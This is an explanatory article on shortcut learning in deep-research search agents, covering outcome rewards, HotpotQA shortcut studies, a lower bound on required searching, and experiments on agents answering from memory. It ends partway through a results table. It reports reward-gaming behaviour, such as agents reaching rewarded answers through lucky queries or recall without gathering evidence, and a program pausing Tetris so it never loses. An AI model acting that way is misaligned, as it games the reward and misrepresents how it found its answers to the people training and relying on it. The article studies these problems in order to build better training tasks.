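# Shortcut learning in the training of deep-research agents, and how to make tasks that require real search

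## Deep-research agents, their training tasks, and what a shortcut is

A deep-research agent is a language model that searches the web, reads pages and searches again over many steps before it answers a question or writes a report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity all offer one. An agent that only has to find an answer is usually called a search agent. Developers train these models on large sets of questions, most of them written by other models, and reward them for correct answers. Some of the questions seem to need twenty searches but can be answered with one lucky query, or with none because the model already remembers the answer. A shortcut is any such way of reaching the rewarded answer without gathering the evidence that the task's designers intended.

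*Deep Research* (Shi, Chen et al., 2025) divides the field into three phases. In the first, systems find the right sources and extract a short answer. In the second, they write structured reports from conflicting material, and in the third, they propose hypotheses and run experiments. Much of the work on training belongs to the first phase.

### How an agent works through a question

*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest version of the loop. The model writes its reasoning and, when it lacks a fact, writes a search query between two special markers. The surrounding software detects the markers, runs the query and adds the results to the text the model is continuing. The model reasons about the new material, then either searches again or writes a final answer. The loop ends when the model answers or the agent reaches its limit on actions. The full record of one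 attempt is called a trajectory, and each use of a search or page-reading tool is called a retrieval call.

HotpotQA is a 2018 dataset of 113,000 questions that crowd workers wrote from pairs of Wikipedia articles. One question is what the IFFHS, a body that keeps football statistics, voted Kasper Schmeichel's father to be in 1992. An agent might search for Kasper Schmeichel's father and read that he is Peter Schmeichel. It would then search for Peter Schmeichel and the 1992 vote, read "World's Best Goalkeeper", and answer. The agent makes two retrieval calls, and it needs the result of the first to write the query for the second. Researchers call this a multi-hop question because it should require linking facts from several documents.

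Current agents run the same loop for much longer. In *LiveBrowseComp*'s (2026) experiments, one tool searches and returns up to ten results with short excerpts, and a second opens a page and summarises it according to a stated goal. An agent can take up to 250 steps before the software forces it to answer.

### Two ways of training, and the questions they need

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate recorded trajectories, usually successful ones from a stronger model. For *OffSeeker* (2026), proprietary models answered questions on the live internet. The developers discarded trajectories with tool errors, bad formatting, wrong answers or poor overall quality, and kept 33,000. Training then raises the probability that the student model gives to the recorded text. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the method as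 stable and good at teaching a model how to call its tools, but says that the student copies one particular way of breaking up a problem and gets no practice in recovering from its own failed searches.

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own attempts, scored by a reward. The common choice is an outcome reward, which depends only on whether the final answer is right. Li and colleagues write it as

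$$R(q,\tau) = g(\hat{y}(\tau),\, y_q^*)$$

where $q$ is the question, $\tau$ the trajectory, $\hat{y}(\tau)$ the answer at its end, $y_q^*$ the reference answer, and $g$ the rule that compares the two. In Search-R1, $g$ is an exact match between two strings. A widely used algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), samples $m$ attempts at the same question and gives attempt $j$ the weight

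$$\hat{A}_j = \frac{R_j - \mathrm{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_m)}{\mathrm{std}(R_1,\dots,R_m)}$$

apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely. Two things follow from the formula. If every attempt succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the weights are zero and the question teaches nothing, so trainers want questions of middling difficulty. And a correct answer after twelve careful searches gets exactly the same weight as a correct answer after one lucky guess.

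Jin and colleagues used the method to raise a 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on seven question-answering datasets to 43.1%, compared with 30.4% for a model from the same family with a single round of retrieval.

Both methods favour questions with one checkable answer. Li and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning needs no expert trajectories, only a question, a reference answer and a reliable way to compare answers. The comparison must be objective and take little compute, because it runs on every attempt. *Dr.Credit* (2026) describes a fairly small training run of 200 steps, each with 32 questions and eight attempts per question, or roughly 51,000 attempts in total. Fine-tuning uses the same kind of check, since a developer can automatically discard wrong trajectories only where a right answer exists. Open-ended tasks, which ask for a report that can be good in several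 ways, need a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader applies. Dr.Credit also trains on reports scored this way, but string matching is far simpler.

The questions themselves mostly come from machines because people write and check them slowly. The main test in the field shows how slowly.

### BrowseComp and BrowseComp-Plus

Jason Wei and colleagues at OpenAI published BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions with short answers, in April 2025. *Improving and Evaluating Open Deep Research Agents* (Allabadi, Bradbury and Malof, 2025) describes how people wrote the questions by working backwards from an answer. They picked a person, place or thing, chose a set of properties that together fit nothing else, and asked for the thing that has them all. One question asks for a short-lived 1990s television series whose cast included an actor born in Tennessee, a Caribbean immigrant, and an actor whose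 father had spent more than three decades in law enforcement. Anyone who already knows the series can check these clues quickly, but they offer no obvious place to start looking for it.

The question writers also made sure that another person could not answer a question within ten minutes, and that the models available at the time failed on it. These checks show that a question was hard for those particular solvers, but not that a later solver must follow the path the writer had in mind. Scores have since risen a great deal. Allabadi and colleagues report that most systems in the original evaluation scored below 10% and the best about 50%. *FORT-Searcher* (Deng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists the model Kimi-K3 at 91.2%.

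A BrowseComp score reveals little about how an agent found its answers. The web changes, commercial search engines differ, and the dataset does not list which pages support which clue. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *BrowseComp-Plus* by fixing the document collection. They gave OpenAI's o3 model each question with its answer and had it look for a page supporting each clue. Human annotators then checked the pages clue by clue and marked those containing the final answer. The benchmark has 830 questions and 100,195 documents, with an average of 6.1 supporting documents per question and many plausible but unhelpful ones. Fourteen students spent more than 400 hours on the labelling, even though the questions already had answers. At that rate, labelling a training set of tens of thousands of questions would be impractical for most laboratories.

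When Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4.1, a model from early 2025, the documents labelled as supporting each answer, it answered 93.49% of the questions correctly. When it had to find the documents with a keyword search engine, it answered 14.58%, and a stronger search engine raised that to 35.42%. For this model, nearly all the difficulty lay in finding the documents rather than reading them. So anything that leads an agent to the right page with little searching removes most of the difficulty.

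### Shortcut learning before agents

The term shortcut learning is older than these systems. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) used it for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. In the paper's toy example, a network is trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars in the training pictures are always in the top right or bottom left corner, and the moons are always in the other two. The network scores well on new pictures with the same layout but drops to chance when the shapes swap positions, because it learned location rather than shape.

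An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, cannot reveal whether a model has learned the location rule or the shape rule, because both pass it. Only a test on which location and shape give different answers can distinguish them. The training data also do not contain the designer's intention, and Geirhos and colleagues concede that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder". They extend the idea to reinforcement learning, where a reward function can have loopholes. Their example is a program that learned to pause Tetris so that it would never lose.

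Shortcuts also appeared in question answering. HotpotQA's standard setting gives a model ten paragraphs, two that a crowd worker used to write the question and eight distractors. *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning* (Min, Wallace and colleagues, 2019) tested a model that reads each paragraph separately, so it cannot link two of them. It scored 67 on F1, a measure of word overlap with the reference answer, when the best published system scored about 70. People scored 87 on 200 questions when given all ten paragraphs, and 82 when one of the two source paragraphs was missing. Of 100 questions sorted by hand, only 27 required two steps. Another 35 were easy because the distractors were weak. For example, if a question asks about an animal and only one paragraph is about an animal, the reader can skip the first step.

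The Schmeichel question has this flaw, and *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts* (Jiang and Bansal, 2019) uses it as an example. Only one paragraph mentions an IFFHS vote in 1992, so a model can find the answer by matching those words, without knowing who Kasper's father is. Jiang and Bansal found such a shortcut in 26 of 50 sampled questions. They then added decoy paragraphs, such as one in which the IFFHS names someone else the World's Best Defender. The correct answer stayed the same, but a standard model's share of exactly right answers fell from 42.3% to 26.7%. Training the same model on data with decoys brought the share back up to 37.7%.

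*Is Multihop QA in DiRe Condition?* (Trivedi, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) examines how much of a model's score comes from such behaviour, which it calls disconnected reasoning. A model reasons this way when it handles the supporting facts separately and never uses one to select another. The test makes two copies of the material, each lacking one of the two essential facts, and takes the more confident of the model's two answers. If that answer is right, the model didn't need to connect the facts. XLNet, a large language model of the time, had an F1 score of 71.9, of which only 17.5 points counted as evidence of connected reasoning. The test shows what a model can get right without connecting the facts, but the model might still connect them when both are present.

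This history matters for agents because HotpotQA later became training data. Jin and colleagues trained Search-R1 on it and on Natural Questions, an earlier set of mostly single-fact questions. But the old findings don't carry over unchanged, since whether a question has a shortcut depends on the text being searched as well as on the question's wording. Search-R1 searches all of Wikipedia, which has many animals and many football awards to choose from. When Min and colleagues ran their one-paragraph model over all of Wikipedia, its score dropped from 67 to 38, partly because the search step often missed the right paragraphs.

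### Three meanings of "shortcut"

Writers on search agents use "shortcut" for three different things. A question may contain a shortcut, an agent may take it in a particular trajectory, and an agent may learn it as a habit that persists on other tasks. Showing one of these does not establish the others.

One example is enough to show that a shortcut is available. It might be a single query whose results settle the answer, or a pair of clues that makes the remaining clues unnecessary. Jiang and Bansal's count of 26 in 50 is this kind of evidence. Deng and colleagues, who sort shortcuts into four risks, add that a shortcut can exist without a given agent finding it. An agent may go through forty pages on a question that one good query would have answered.

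Researchers can check whether an agent took the shortcut by reading its trajectory, the log of its steps. The log shows how many retrieval calls the agent made, when the answer first appeared, and whether the model named the answer before it appeared in any retrieved text. An image classifier outputs a label without a readable record like this. Each trajectory covers only one attempt, though, and the same agent may search properly the next time.

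Showing that an agent has learned a shortcut as a habit takes the most evidence. A low number of searches on a new test can mislead. On BrowseComp-Plus, a 32-billion-parameter version of Search-R1 made fewer than two searches per question, which looks like a habit left over from easy training questions, but Chen and colleagues also ran Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, and it made fewer than one. A convincing test compares agents whose training differed in one known respect, on tasks where the shortcut no longer works.

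*PhantomEnvironments* (2026) comes close to this. It trained agents in fictional worlds, some on chains of linked facts and others on chains with extra descriptive conditions. The extra conditions happened to let an agent find the answer by entering the whole question as a query. On real-world tests, the agent trained with these conditions still entered the whole question as its first search in the overwhelming majority of trajectories, and mostly just reworded it when the search failed. The agent trained on plain chains broke the question into parts and answered more questions correctly.

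*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports a more artificial but better controlled case. The experimenters planted an irrelevant tag, resembling a web index number, in factual training questions, where searching helps. When they then added the tag to maths problems that didn't call for searching, needless searching rose by 39.2 on one maths test and 19.9 on another, on the paper's own measure. The reverse experiment, which planted a tag suggesting computer code in maths training questions, had much weaker effects, although the training data were just as lopsided. So a shortcut can be present throughout training without becoming a strong habit. One possible reason is that the model may pick up a cue mainly where it is learning something, since accuracy rose steadily on the factual questions during training but hardly moved on the maths ones.

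### Guessing and checking

A fast answer can still be legitimate. Professional researchers often start from a hunch and look for a document that would confirm or refute it. BrowseComp suits this method because its answers are hard to find but easy to check. A football fan given the Schmeichel question would think of Peter Schmeichel at once and look up the vote, which wouldn't be cheating.

Deng and colleagues also note that an agent may arrive at an answer early in a trajectory and spend the rest of its searches verifying it. The log therefore has to show what the agent did after its guess. An agent has done research if it checks every clue and drops its candidate when one fails, but not if it searches only for pages that mention the candidate or stops at the first sentence that agrees, even if the answer is right. It is harder to judge whether the agent relied on memory, because a model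 can recall the correct answer and then check it properly.

When an agent guesses an answer and checks it properly, the user is no worse off than if the agent had found it by searching. But the trajectory may be less useful for training a search agent, because it contains little searching for a model to imitate or for a reward to reinforce.

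## How a question with many clues can be answered in one search

Min and colleagues sorted 100 HotpotQA questions by hand. One asks which American industrialist, known as the father of modern American shipbuilding, founded Kaiser Ventures. Kaiser Ventures had only one founder, so a reader can look up the company and ignore the rest of the question. They classed 26 of the 100 questions as this type. Adding harder distractor paragraphs or moving from ten paragraphs to the open web doesn't fix such a question, because the extra clues stay unnecessary however much text surrounds the answer.

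Questions for search agents usually have more clues than this, a clue being one factual condition that the answer must satisfy. Developers often start from an evidence graph, a network of entities and sourced facts, and turn part of it into a question. The agent never sees the graph. It needs only enough clues to single out the answer, so a question built from a large graph can be easier than it looks. Deng and colleagues developed a theory of how much searching a question requires and used it to design FORT, their method for generating training questions.

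### The cheapest valid route

In the theory, a question consists of a set of candidates $X$, a set of clues $C$ and a search tool. The paper's running example asks for a botanist, so the candidates are botanists. The clues are that the botanist described a fern named after a mountain range, had a doctoral advisor who also supervised the discoverer of a certain orchid, and was president of a botanical society in a year whose digits add up to seven (such as 2005, 2014 or 2023). The definition includes the search tool because the same clues can be easy with one search engine and hard with another.

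For any subset $P$ of the clues, let $\mathrm{Ans}(P)$ be the set of candidates that satisfy every clue in $P$. The full set of clues leaves only the correct answer, $y^*$, but a smaller subset may do so too. Any subset with $\mathrm{Ans}(P)=\{y^*\}$ is an identifying subset. For example, if only one botanist ever named a fern after a mountain range, the fern clue is an identifying subset by itself.

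A route is an ordered list of queries. To be valid for a subset $P$, it must return text that verifies every clue in $P$ for the correct answer. Each query must also be executable when the agent issues it, meaning every name, date or other specific value it needs already appears in the question or in text from earlier queries. For example, an agent can't look up the advisor's other students before it knows who the advisor was.

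Let $Q(P)$ be the number of queries in the shortest valid route for $P$. The cheapest valid route for the whole question is then

$$Q^* = \min_{P:\ \mathrm{Ans}(P)=\{y^*\}} Q(P)$$

The minimum covers all identifying subsets, including those the question's writer never noticed, so a question built from twenty linked facts can still have a $Q^*$ of 1.

### A lower bound on the searching

$Q^*$ is the length of a route for someone who already knows where it leads. To connect it to solving, Deng and colleagues imagine a reference solver that works only from evidence. This solver issues only executable queries. It never guesses, so it can give an answer only after the text it has retrieved verifies an identifying subset of clues for that answer. It also has no prior knowledge of the entities in the question and cannot recall the target from memory, although it can read normally and combine the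 facts it finds. Let $D(q)$ be the lowest average number of retrieval calls that any solver of this kind needs on its successful attempts at question $q$. The main result is

$$D(q)\ \ge\ Q^*\ \ge\ \min_{P}\ \max\{M(P),\ \mathrm{dep}(P)\}$$

where the minimum is again over identifying subsets.

$M(P)$ is the fewest retrievals that would return all the evidence for $P$ if the agent could issue any query at any time, even one containing a name it has not yet discovered. It depends on how widely the evidence is spread. $\mathrm{dep}(P)$ depends on the order in which the agent can find things. Queries form a chain when each one after the first needs a name or fact from the result of the one before it. $\mathrm{dep}(P)$ is the number of queries in the longest chain, measured on the valid route where that chain is shortest.

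To prove this, suppose the reference solver gives an answer. It doesn't guess, so it has verified some identifying subset, and only the correct answer satisfies that subset, so its answer is correct. All its queries were executable, so they form a valid route for that subset. The solver therefore made at least as many queries as the valid route with the fewest queries. This holds for every successful attempt, so it holds for the average and for the best possible solver, which gives $D(q)\ge Q^*$.

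For the other inequality, take the shortest valid route for any identifying subset $P$. The route retrieves all the evidence for $P$, so it has at least $M(P)$ queries. Its longest chain has at least $\mathrm{dep}(P)$ queries, so the route is at least as long as the larger of $M(P)$ and $\mathrm{dep}(P)$. We can't add the two bounds, because a single query can supply both evidence for one clue and the name needed to look up another.

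*SearchAtlas* (Sang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of how search agents use the text they retrieve, draws a related distinction between parallel clues, which an agent can check in any order, and sequential clues, where it must resolve one before it can look up another. When the clues are purely parallel, no query depends on the result of another, and $M$ sets the bound. When they are sequential, $\mathrm{dep}$ can keep the bound high even if a few pages hold all the evidence.

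### A worked example

Suppose a question asks for a violinist and gives five clues. She grew up in a village whose ferry sank in the 1930s, she attended the village school, her music teacher there published a memoir, she played in an orchestra that the memoir describes, and she won a prize at a certain national competition. It takes all five clues to identify her. Each clue has its own supporting page, and each query returns one page.

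A news report about the ferry gives the name of the village. With that name, the agent can find a history of the school. The history names the teacher, whose name leads to the memoir, and the memoir names the orchestra, whose concert programme lists its players. These four queries must be made in this order. The agent can search for the list of prizewinners at any time. The evidence lies on five pages and the longest chain has four queries, so the bound is 5.

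Now make three changes to the example, each on top of the one before.

| Version of the question | $M$ | $\mathrm{dep}$ | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five clues on five pages | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| One page supports three of the clues | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| The question also names the orchestra | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| One clue also fits only one person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

In the second version, the orchestra has a website that quotes the teacher's memoir and lists the players with their prizes. The ferry report, the school history and the website now contain all the evidence. But the agent needs the memoir to learn which orchestra to look for, so the chain still takes four queries.

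Once the question names the orchestra, the agent can skip the memoir and open the website. Several players still fit the three clues on the website, so the agent must also check the village and the school, and it still can't search for the school until it knows the village's name.

In the last version, the clue about the orchestra specifies that she was the first woman to lead it. Only one person fits, and the website confirms it. One query is now enough to answer the question, so $Q^*$ is 1. The question still has five clues, so a reader who judged difficulty by counting clues would think it as hard as before.

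In all four versions the minimum number of queries equals the bound, but a question can require more queries than the bound. If the question in the third version named the teacher instead of the orchestra, the bound would again be 3, but the agent would need four queries because it would have to fetch the memoir just to learn the orchestra's name. The bound doesn't count such queries when they lie outside the longest chain.

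### Four ways in which questions become easier

Deng and colleagues identify four risks in writing such questions and illustrate each with a question from a public training dataset. These examples show how each shortcut works but don't measure how common it is.

One page may support several clues, which lowers $M$. The paper calls this evidence co-coverage. In its example, the question asks for the formal name of a Pacific holding company that grew out of businesses started in Apia in the early 1900s by a prominent figure in local hospitality. The agent's first query, "Apia Samoa early 1900s holding company founded by hospitality entrepreneur", combined most of these clues. One search result named the correct answer, Grey Investment Group, and described it as a Samoan investment company with tourism and hospitality businesses and assets across the Pacific.

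$Q^*$ may have been greater than 1 in this case. The search result, as the paper summarises it, matches the region and the line of business but doesn't mention the founder or the early 1900s, so the reference solver might have had to search again before it was allowed to answer. This hardly matters for an agent in training, because it could have answered after that one query and received the full outcome reward.

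A single clue may also be so specific that searching for it alone reveals the answer. One question asks for the mid-twentieth-century year in which four things happened, including an international convention on displaced persons and a martial arts contest in a country crossed by the Paraná River. The agent searched only for the clue about the first regular colour programmes on a US television network, in the last week of June. The results pointed to June 1951, so the agent took 1951 as its main candidate and used the other clues to check it.

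This question was especially weak because its answer was a year. There are only a few dozen years in the middle of a century, and nearly any datable event narrows them to one. The convention would have identified the year as well as the broadcast did. Selectivity has no term of its own in the bound because it affects route length only indirectly, by determining which subsets of clues are identifying and so which routes count towards the minimum. In practice, a clue that leaves two or three candidates can also save a lot of searching, because the agent can test those candidates directly instead of looking for more.

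Exposed constants are names, dates, numbers or phrases that appear in a question although the agent should have had to find them. They shorten chains, as the orchestra's name did in the worked example. The paper's example is a long question about a regional leader of a forestry union in the late 1980s. The question describes the leader's city by the Indigenous origin of its name and its airport's temperature readings, and mentions a professional pickleball player who shares the leader's name. It also includes the leader's public statement that people in the province want to work, not protest. In the second round of searching, the agent searched for that statement almost word for word, along with the union's initials and the city's name. The results named Jack Munro.

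The phrase was searchable and also highly selective, pointing to one man, so the case belongs under both headings. The question could be repaired in two ways. Paraphrasing the statement would make it harder to match, while replacing it with a fact that is true of many union leaders would remove the problem even for a search engine that matches meanings rather than words.

The solver may already know the answer. One question starts from a coastal town with a mechanical marvel from the age of telegraphy, then leads to a Roman conqueror associated with the town, the river he crossed in defiance of the republic, a naval battle, and the death of a legendary queen. Before its first search, the agent proposed Cleopatra and connected the clues to Caesar and the battle of Actium. Her name appeared in retrieved text only after the agent had used it in a query.

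This shortcut, which Deng and colleagues call prior-knowledge binding, leaves the cheapest valid route as it was. A solver without the knowledge would still have to do the searching. To keep the two effects apart, they write the average cost of a particular agent $\pi$ on its successful attempts as

$$\Omega(q,\pi) = D(q) - U_\pi(q)$$

where $U_\pi(q)$ is the number of retrieval calls that the agent saves compared with the reference solver. Knowledge and lucky guesses raise $U$. It can also be negative, since a real agent may repeat queries or follow dead ends. A question can thus be well built and still teach one particular model very little about searching, and a newer model with broader knowledge may find it easier than the model for which its writers designed it.

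### Three measures from trajectories

Deng and colleagues run one strong agent on a set of questions and compute three measures from the trajectories that end in a correct answer.

Solving cost is the average number of retrieval calls in successful trajectories. It measures how much the agent searched, but not whether it needed to. It also excludes failures, so it can be very low even when the questions are hard. This happens, for example, if an agent answers one question in ten with a lucky search and runs out of steps on the other nine. Solving cost is therefore informative only together with the success rate.

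Answer hit time is the first round in which the correct answer appears anywhere, either in retrieved text or in the model's own text:

$$T_{\mathrm{hit}} = \min\{T_{\mathrm{tool}},\ T_{\mathrm{model}}\}$$

Here $T_{\mathrm{tool}}$ is the first round in which retrieved text contains the answer or a recognised variant of it, and $T_{\mathrm{model}}$ is the first round in which the model writes it. Round 0 covers everything before the first search. The hit time is 1 for Grey Investment Group and 0 for Cleopatra. If an agent finds an answer in round 1 and then makes forty calls to check it, its solving cost is high, but its very low hit time reveals the shortcut.

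Hit time and solving cost have different units, because an agent may send several queries in one round. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran six agents on BrowseComp-Plus, and the agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.9 queries per round. One agent made about 1.6 times as many queries as another but took three times as many rounds. For agents that batch their queries, subtracting the hit time from the solving cost would not give the number of searches after the answer appeared.

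A hit also requires only that the answer's text appear on a page, whether or not the page supports the answer. This matters little for a name like Grey Investment Group, but a year such as 1951 can appear on an unrelated page, and the measured hit time will then be too early.

To check the measure, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5.5 read 200 successful trajectories on FORT questions and 200 on questions from other open datasets, and trace which searches depended on earlier results. Trajectories with later hit times tended to have longer chains of dependent searches before the answer appeared, but the relationship was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.36 for FORT and 0.31 for the other datasets. A late hit time is therefore some evidence that a question forces step-by-step searching, but an agent can also reach the answer late because it searched badly.

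The answer-before-evidence indicator flags a trajectory if the model names the correct answer before any retrieved text contains it ($T_{\mathrm{model}} < T_{\mathrm{tool}}$). The answer-before-evidence rate is the share of successful trajectories that are flagged. Three annotators with graduate-level research training checked 100 flagged and 100 unflagged trajectories in random order, without knowing which were which. They found that the model had proposed the answer before it had supporting evidence in 89% of the flagged trajectories and 3% of the unflagged ones.

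The indicator therefore detects its target behaviour fairly accurately. When it flags few trajectories, its false positives and false negatives roughly cancel. If the same error rates held for a dataset where it flagged 10% of trajectories, annotators would find the behaviour in about 12%.

But the annotators could see only what the model had written. A model may recall an answer without writing it in its visible text, then choose queries that lead straight to it. It may also recall only an intermediate fact. In the Jack Munro trajectory, the query that found the answer contained "IWA" and "Kelowna", neither of which is in the question. These terms may have come from the agent's first search or from the model's memory. If they came from memory, the agent skipped part of the intended search without triggering the indicator. Sang and colleagues use a broader test, which marks any part of a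 query that comes neither from the question nor from earlier results. They acknowledge that this test still misses knowledge that influences the model without appearing in the log.

### Where the theory stops

Nobody can calculate $Q^*$ for a real question on the open web. To know how many candidates satisfy a subset of clues, a researcher would need a complete list of candidates and the facts about each. To find the shortest route, the researcher would also need to know what every possible query returns. Measuring $U$ would require knowing what a model remembers and how it would have searched without those memories.

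A fixed document collection makes part of this easier. Liu and colleagues report that, of the supporting documents annotators marked for each BrowseComp-Plus question, an average of 2.9 are each sufficient to derive the answer. But the labels don't show which queries would find those documents, or which smaller sets of clues would identify the answer.

The trajectories don't show the shortest route to an answer either, because the length of a search chain depends heavily on the agent as well as on the question. Sang and colleagues ran five agents on the same 150 BrowseComp questions and found that the median length of their chains of dependent queries ranged from 2 to 26. Some of this range reflects failure, since the agent with the shortest chains answered only 4% of the questions correctly. But two agents that used the same software with different models had median depths of 3 and 16 on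 BrowseComp, and their accuracy over all three benchmarks in the study was nearly the same, at 58% and 57%.

Another limitation is that $Q^*$ assumes a known target, so it may count a short route that is hard to find. Suppose that one page in a parish newsletter confirms every clue about the violinist, and that an odd but executable combination of words would bring it up. $Q^*$ is then 1, although hardly any agent would think of that query. *Glasseek* (2026) describes another method for generating search questions, which relies on the same difference between checking an answer and finding it. The method starts from a known answer, so it can verify the clues directly, while an agent working towards the answer has to search more broadly. BrowseComp's questions, such as the one about the television series, are hard for the same reason.

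So a high $Q^*$ guarantees that a solver without prior knowledge has to search a lot, but a question with a low $Q^*$ can still be hard. The gap between $Q^*$ and $D(q)$ depends largely on how many candidates the solver has to consider before it finds the right one. A developer who rejected every question with a short valid route would lose some good training material, because the harmful questions are only those whose short route an agent is likely to find.

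Running a capable agent is therefore a useful test, but it only gives an upper bound on $Q^*$. If the agent succeeds without guessing or relying on memory, its trajectory is a valid route, so $Q^*$ cannot exceed the trajectory's length. Even if that trajectory is long, a shorter route may exist.

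## Answering from memory and searching only to confirm

A model that remembers an answer can skip the search, or search only to confirm it. *LiveBrowseComp*, from May 2026, examines how much this contributes to scores on current benchmarks. It reports three experiments on recent models, then introduces a benchmark built from facts too new for those models to have learned.

### Answering without tools

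In the first experiment, six models answered questions without any tools. The questions came from BrowseComp, its Chinese counterpart BrowseComp-ZH, the expert-written Humanity's Last Exam, and GAIA, a set of tasks for general assistants. A model got credit for a question if at least one of its four tries was right. Scores ranged from 20.4% to 62.0% and averaged 38.9%.

Without tools, MiniMax M2.5 had the highest score on BrowseComp itself, 44.5%, but this isn't typical. Five other models scored between 19.7% and 25.5% on the subset used in BrowseComp-Plus. With tools, MiniMax M2.5 answered 73.0% of BrowseComp within four tries, so memory could account for about three-fifths of its successes. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4% without tools and 69.8% with them, so memory could account for less than a third of its successes. *UNIBROWSE* (2026) reports a similar pattern on tasks that involve searching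 with images as well as text, with Gemini 3.1 Pro averaging 38.6% without tools and 63.2% with them.

Guessing explains little of the result, even though the closed-book prompt encouraged educated guesses and four tries left room for luck. With the same set-up, the models answered fewer than 2% of the questions in LiveBrowseComp, a later set about recent facts. Most of the closed-book successes must therefore come from something the models learned in training.

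A model that answers from memory may be recalling general knowledge or the benchmark itself. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) distinguishes between a test question that leaks into training data and a question whose source documents are in the training data. Keeping the test secret prevents only the first. MiniMax M2.5's score is odd because, at 230 billion parameters, it is the smallest open model in the study, and smaller models usually remember fewer facts. Leaked questions could explain the score, but a closed-book test can't show whether they do.

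The experiment also shows only that the shortcut is available, not that a model with tools takes it.

### Removing the evidence

The second LiveBrowseComp experiment used BrowseComp-Plus because its documents are labelled, which made it possible to build a search index without any that support a clue or contain the answer. The agents could search as usual but could find only irrelevant or misleading pages. Average success within four tries fell from 26.1% without tools to 6.2% with this search tool, and all six models did worse.

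*LiveBrowseComp* takes this as a sign that agents use search mainly to confirm their own hypotheses, and do badly when nothing confirms them. The argument depends on the gap between the two scores, since the models could produce about a quarter of the answers from memory but rarely gave them after searching. The low score alone isn't enough, because an agent that relied entirely on evidence would also score close to zero on an index that contains none.

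One reason may be that the remaining pages misled them. Chen and colleagues collected these pages by having GPT-4o split each question into about seven simpler queries and saving the Google results, which left an average of 76 of these pages per question. Because each query covered only part of a question, many of the pages probably fit a clue or two. An agent that abandons a correct memory for a candidate it finds there has trusted the retrieved text too much. An agent that searches only to confirm what it already believes is less likely to make this mistake.

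The instructions also differed. The closed-book prompt told models to make their best guess when uncertain, while the default search prompt, which most of the models used, told them to cross-check sources and avoid unsupported speculation. An agent that remembers the right answer but withholds it after finding no support is following the search prompt. Many users would want that, but it counts as a failure in the experiment.

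Other agents may not have finished, because the software forced an answer when a run reached the step limit or 256,000 tokens of text. Fruitless searches are more likely to reach such limits. *EvoBrowseComp* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much limits can matter on another set of questions about recent facts, where agents could make 40 tool calls. At its highest reasoning setting, DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded the limit on 75.5% of the English questions and answered 16.5% correctly. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit on 38.8% and answered 34.5% correctly.

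The published success rates don't distinguish between these explanations. A better test would use the same prompt throughout and add a condition in which the search tool returns nothing. If agents kept their remembered answers when it returned nothing but abandoned them when it returned misleading pages, the pages would be the cause. The experiment does show that an agent with a search tool seldom gives a correct answer that no document supports. Memory alone therefore can't explain high scores on BrowseComp, although memory followed by a quick check still could.

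### Where the queries come from

In the third experiment, the researchers examined trajectories on BrowseComp-Plus and traced where the key information in each search query first appeared. If it appeared in the model's reasoning before it appeared in any search result, they classed the query as coming from the model. More than half of every model's queries were of this kind, and the share rose to over 60% in later rounds.

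A model can come up with a query itself without remembering the answer. It may be testing one of many candidates, most of which will be wrong. A name may also appear first in the model's reasoning because the model inferred it from two retrieved pages. The answer-before-evidence indicator described earlier is a closer measure of answering from memory, because it counts only cases where the model names the correct answer before finding evidence for it.

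The experimenters also measured how often agents used the supporting evidence they retrieved, counting it as used if it appeared in the model's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds. The share ranged from 24.7% for GLM 5.1 to 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2. Some of the unused evidence may have been unnecessary, since an agent has little reason to mention a page about a clue it has already settled. Even so, the figures fit poorly with the idea that agents search to confirm correct memories, because such an agent should use a page that supports its answer. It seems more likely that the agents were often pursuing a wrong candidate, or overlooked the evidence in a long list of results.

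The number of search rounds is better evidence that agents remember an answer and search only to confirm it. On BrowseComp, the agents settled a cluster of questions within very few rounds, and this cluster largely disappears on LiveBrowseComp. But the cluster could also come from questions that one good query can answer. LiveBrowseComp may have fewer of these, because its question writers had to make sure that the answer did not appear in the first three pages of results from searching the question's own wording.

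### Questions about the previous 90 days

LiveBrowseComp builds its questions from public databases of news, films, video games, software vulnerabilities, sports results and earthquakes. It uses only events from the previous 90 days that had attracted little attention. For example, its filters reduced 459,000 news articles to about 1,000 and favoured films with few votes and no box-office revenue. It also excludes facts that might still change, such as league standings.

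Annotators then wrote questions with several clues, at least one of which depended on a fact from those 90 days. One question asks for the title of an art film about diaspora whose director also plays the lead. Two companies produced it, one named after a budgeting method from the 1970s in which every cycle starts from zero. The answer is *Where do I go from Here?*, an eight-minute film released in March 2026.

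A separate team followed each question's chain of evidence and rejected the question if they found older pages that could replace all the recent ones. Four models then attempted every question eight times each to generate alternative answers, and reviewers rejected a question if any of these answers also fit. Finally, three people tried each question, and questions that any of them solved within 30 minutes were dropped. This left 335 questions.

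To compare LiveBrowseComp's difficulty with BrowseComp's, the developers had another group of people attempt questions from both sets, spending at least two hours on a question before giving up. The group solved 30% of the BrowseComp questions and 31% of the LiveBrowseComp questions.

With tools, 11 models scored 28.0% to 43.2% on the new questions, averaged over four tries, compared with 51.4% to 77.3% on BrowseComp. The table shows the six models that were also tested with the evidence removed. Its first two columns give success within four tries on BrowseComp-Plus, and the next two give average scores with normal search.

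| Model | No tools | Evidence removed | BrowseComp | LiveBrowseComp | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5 | 8.0 | 60.4 | 28.0 | 32.4 |
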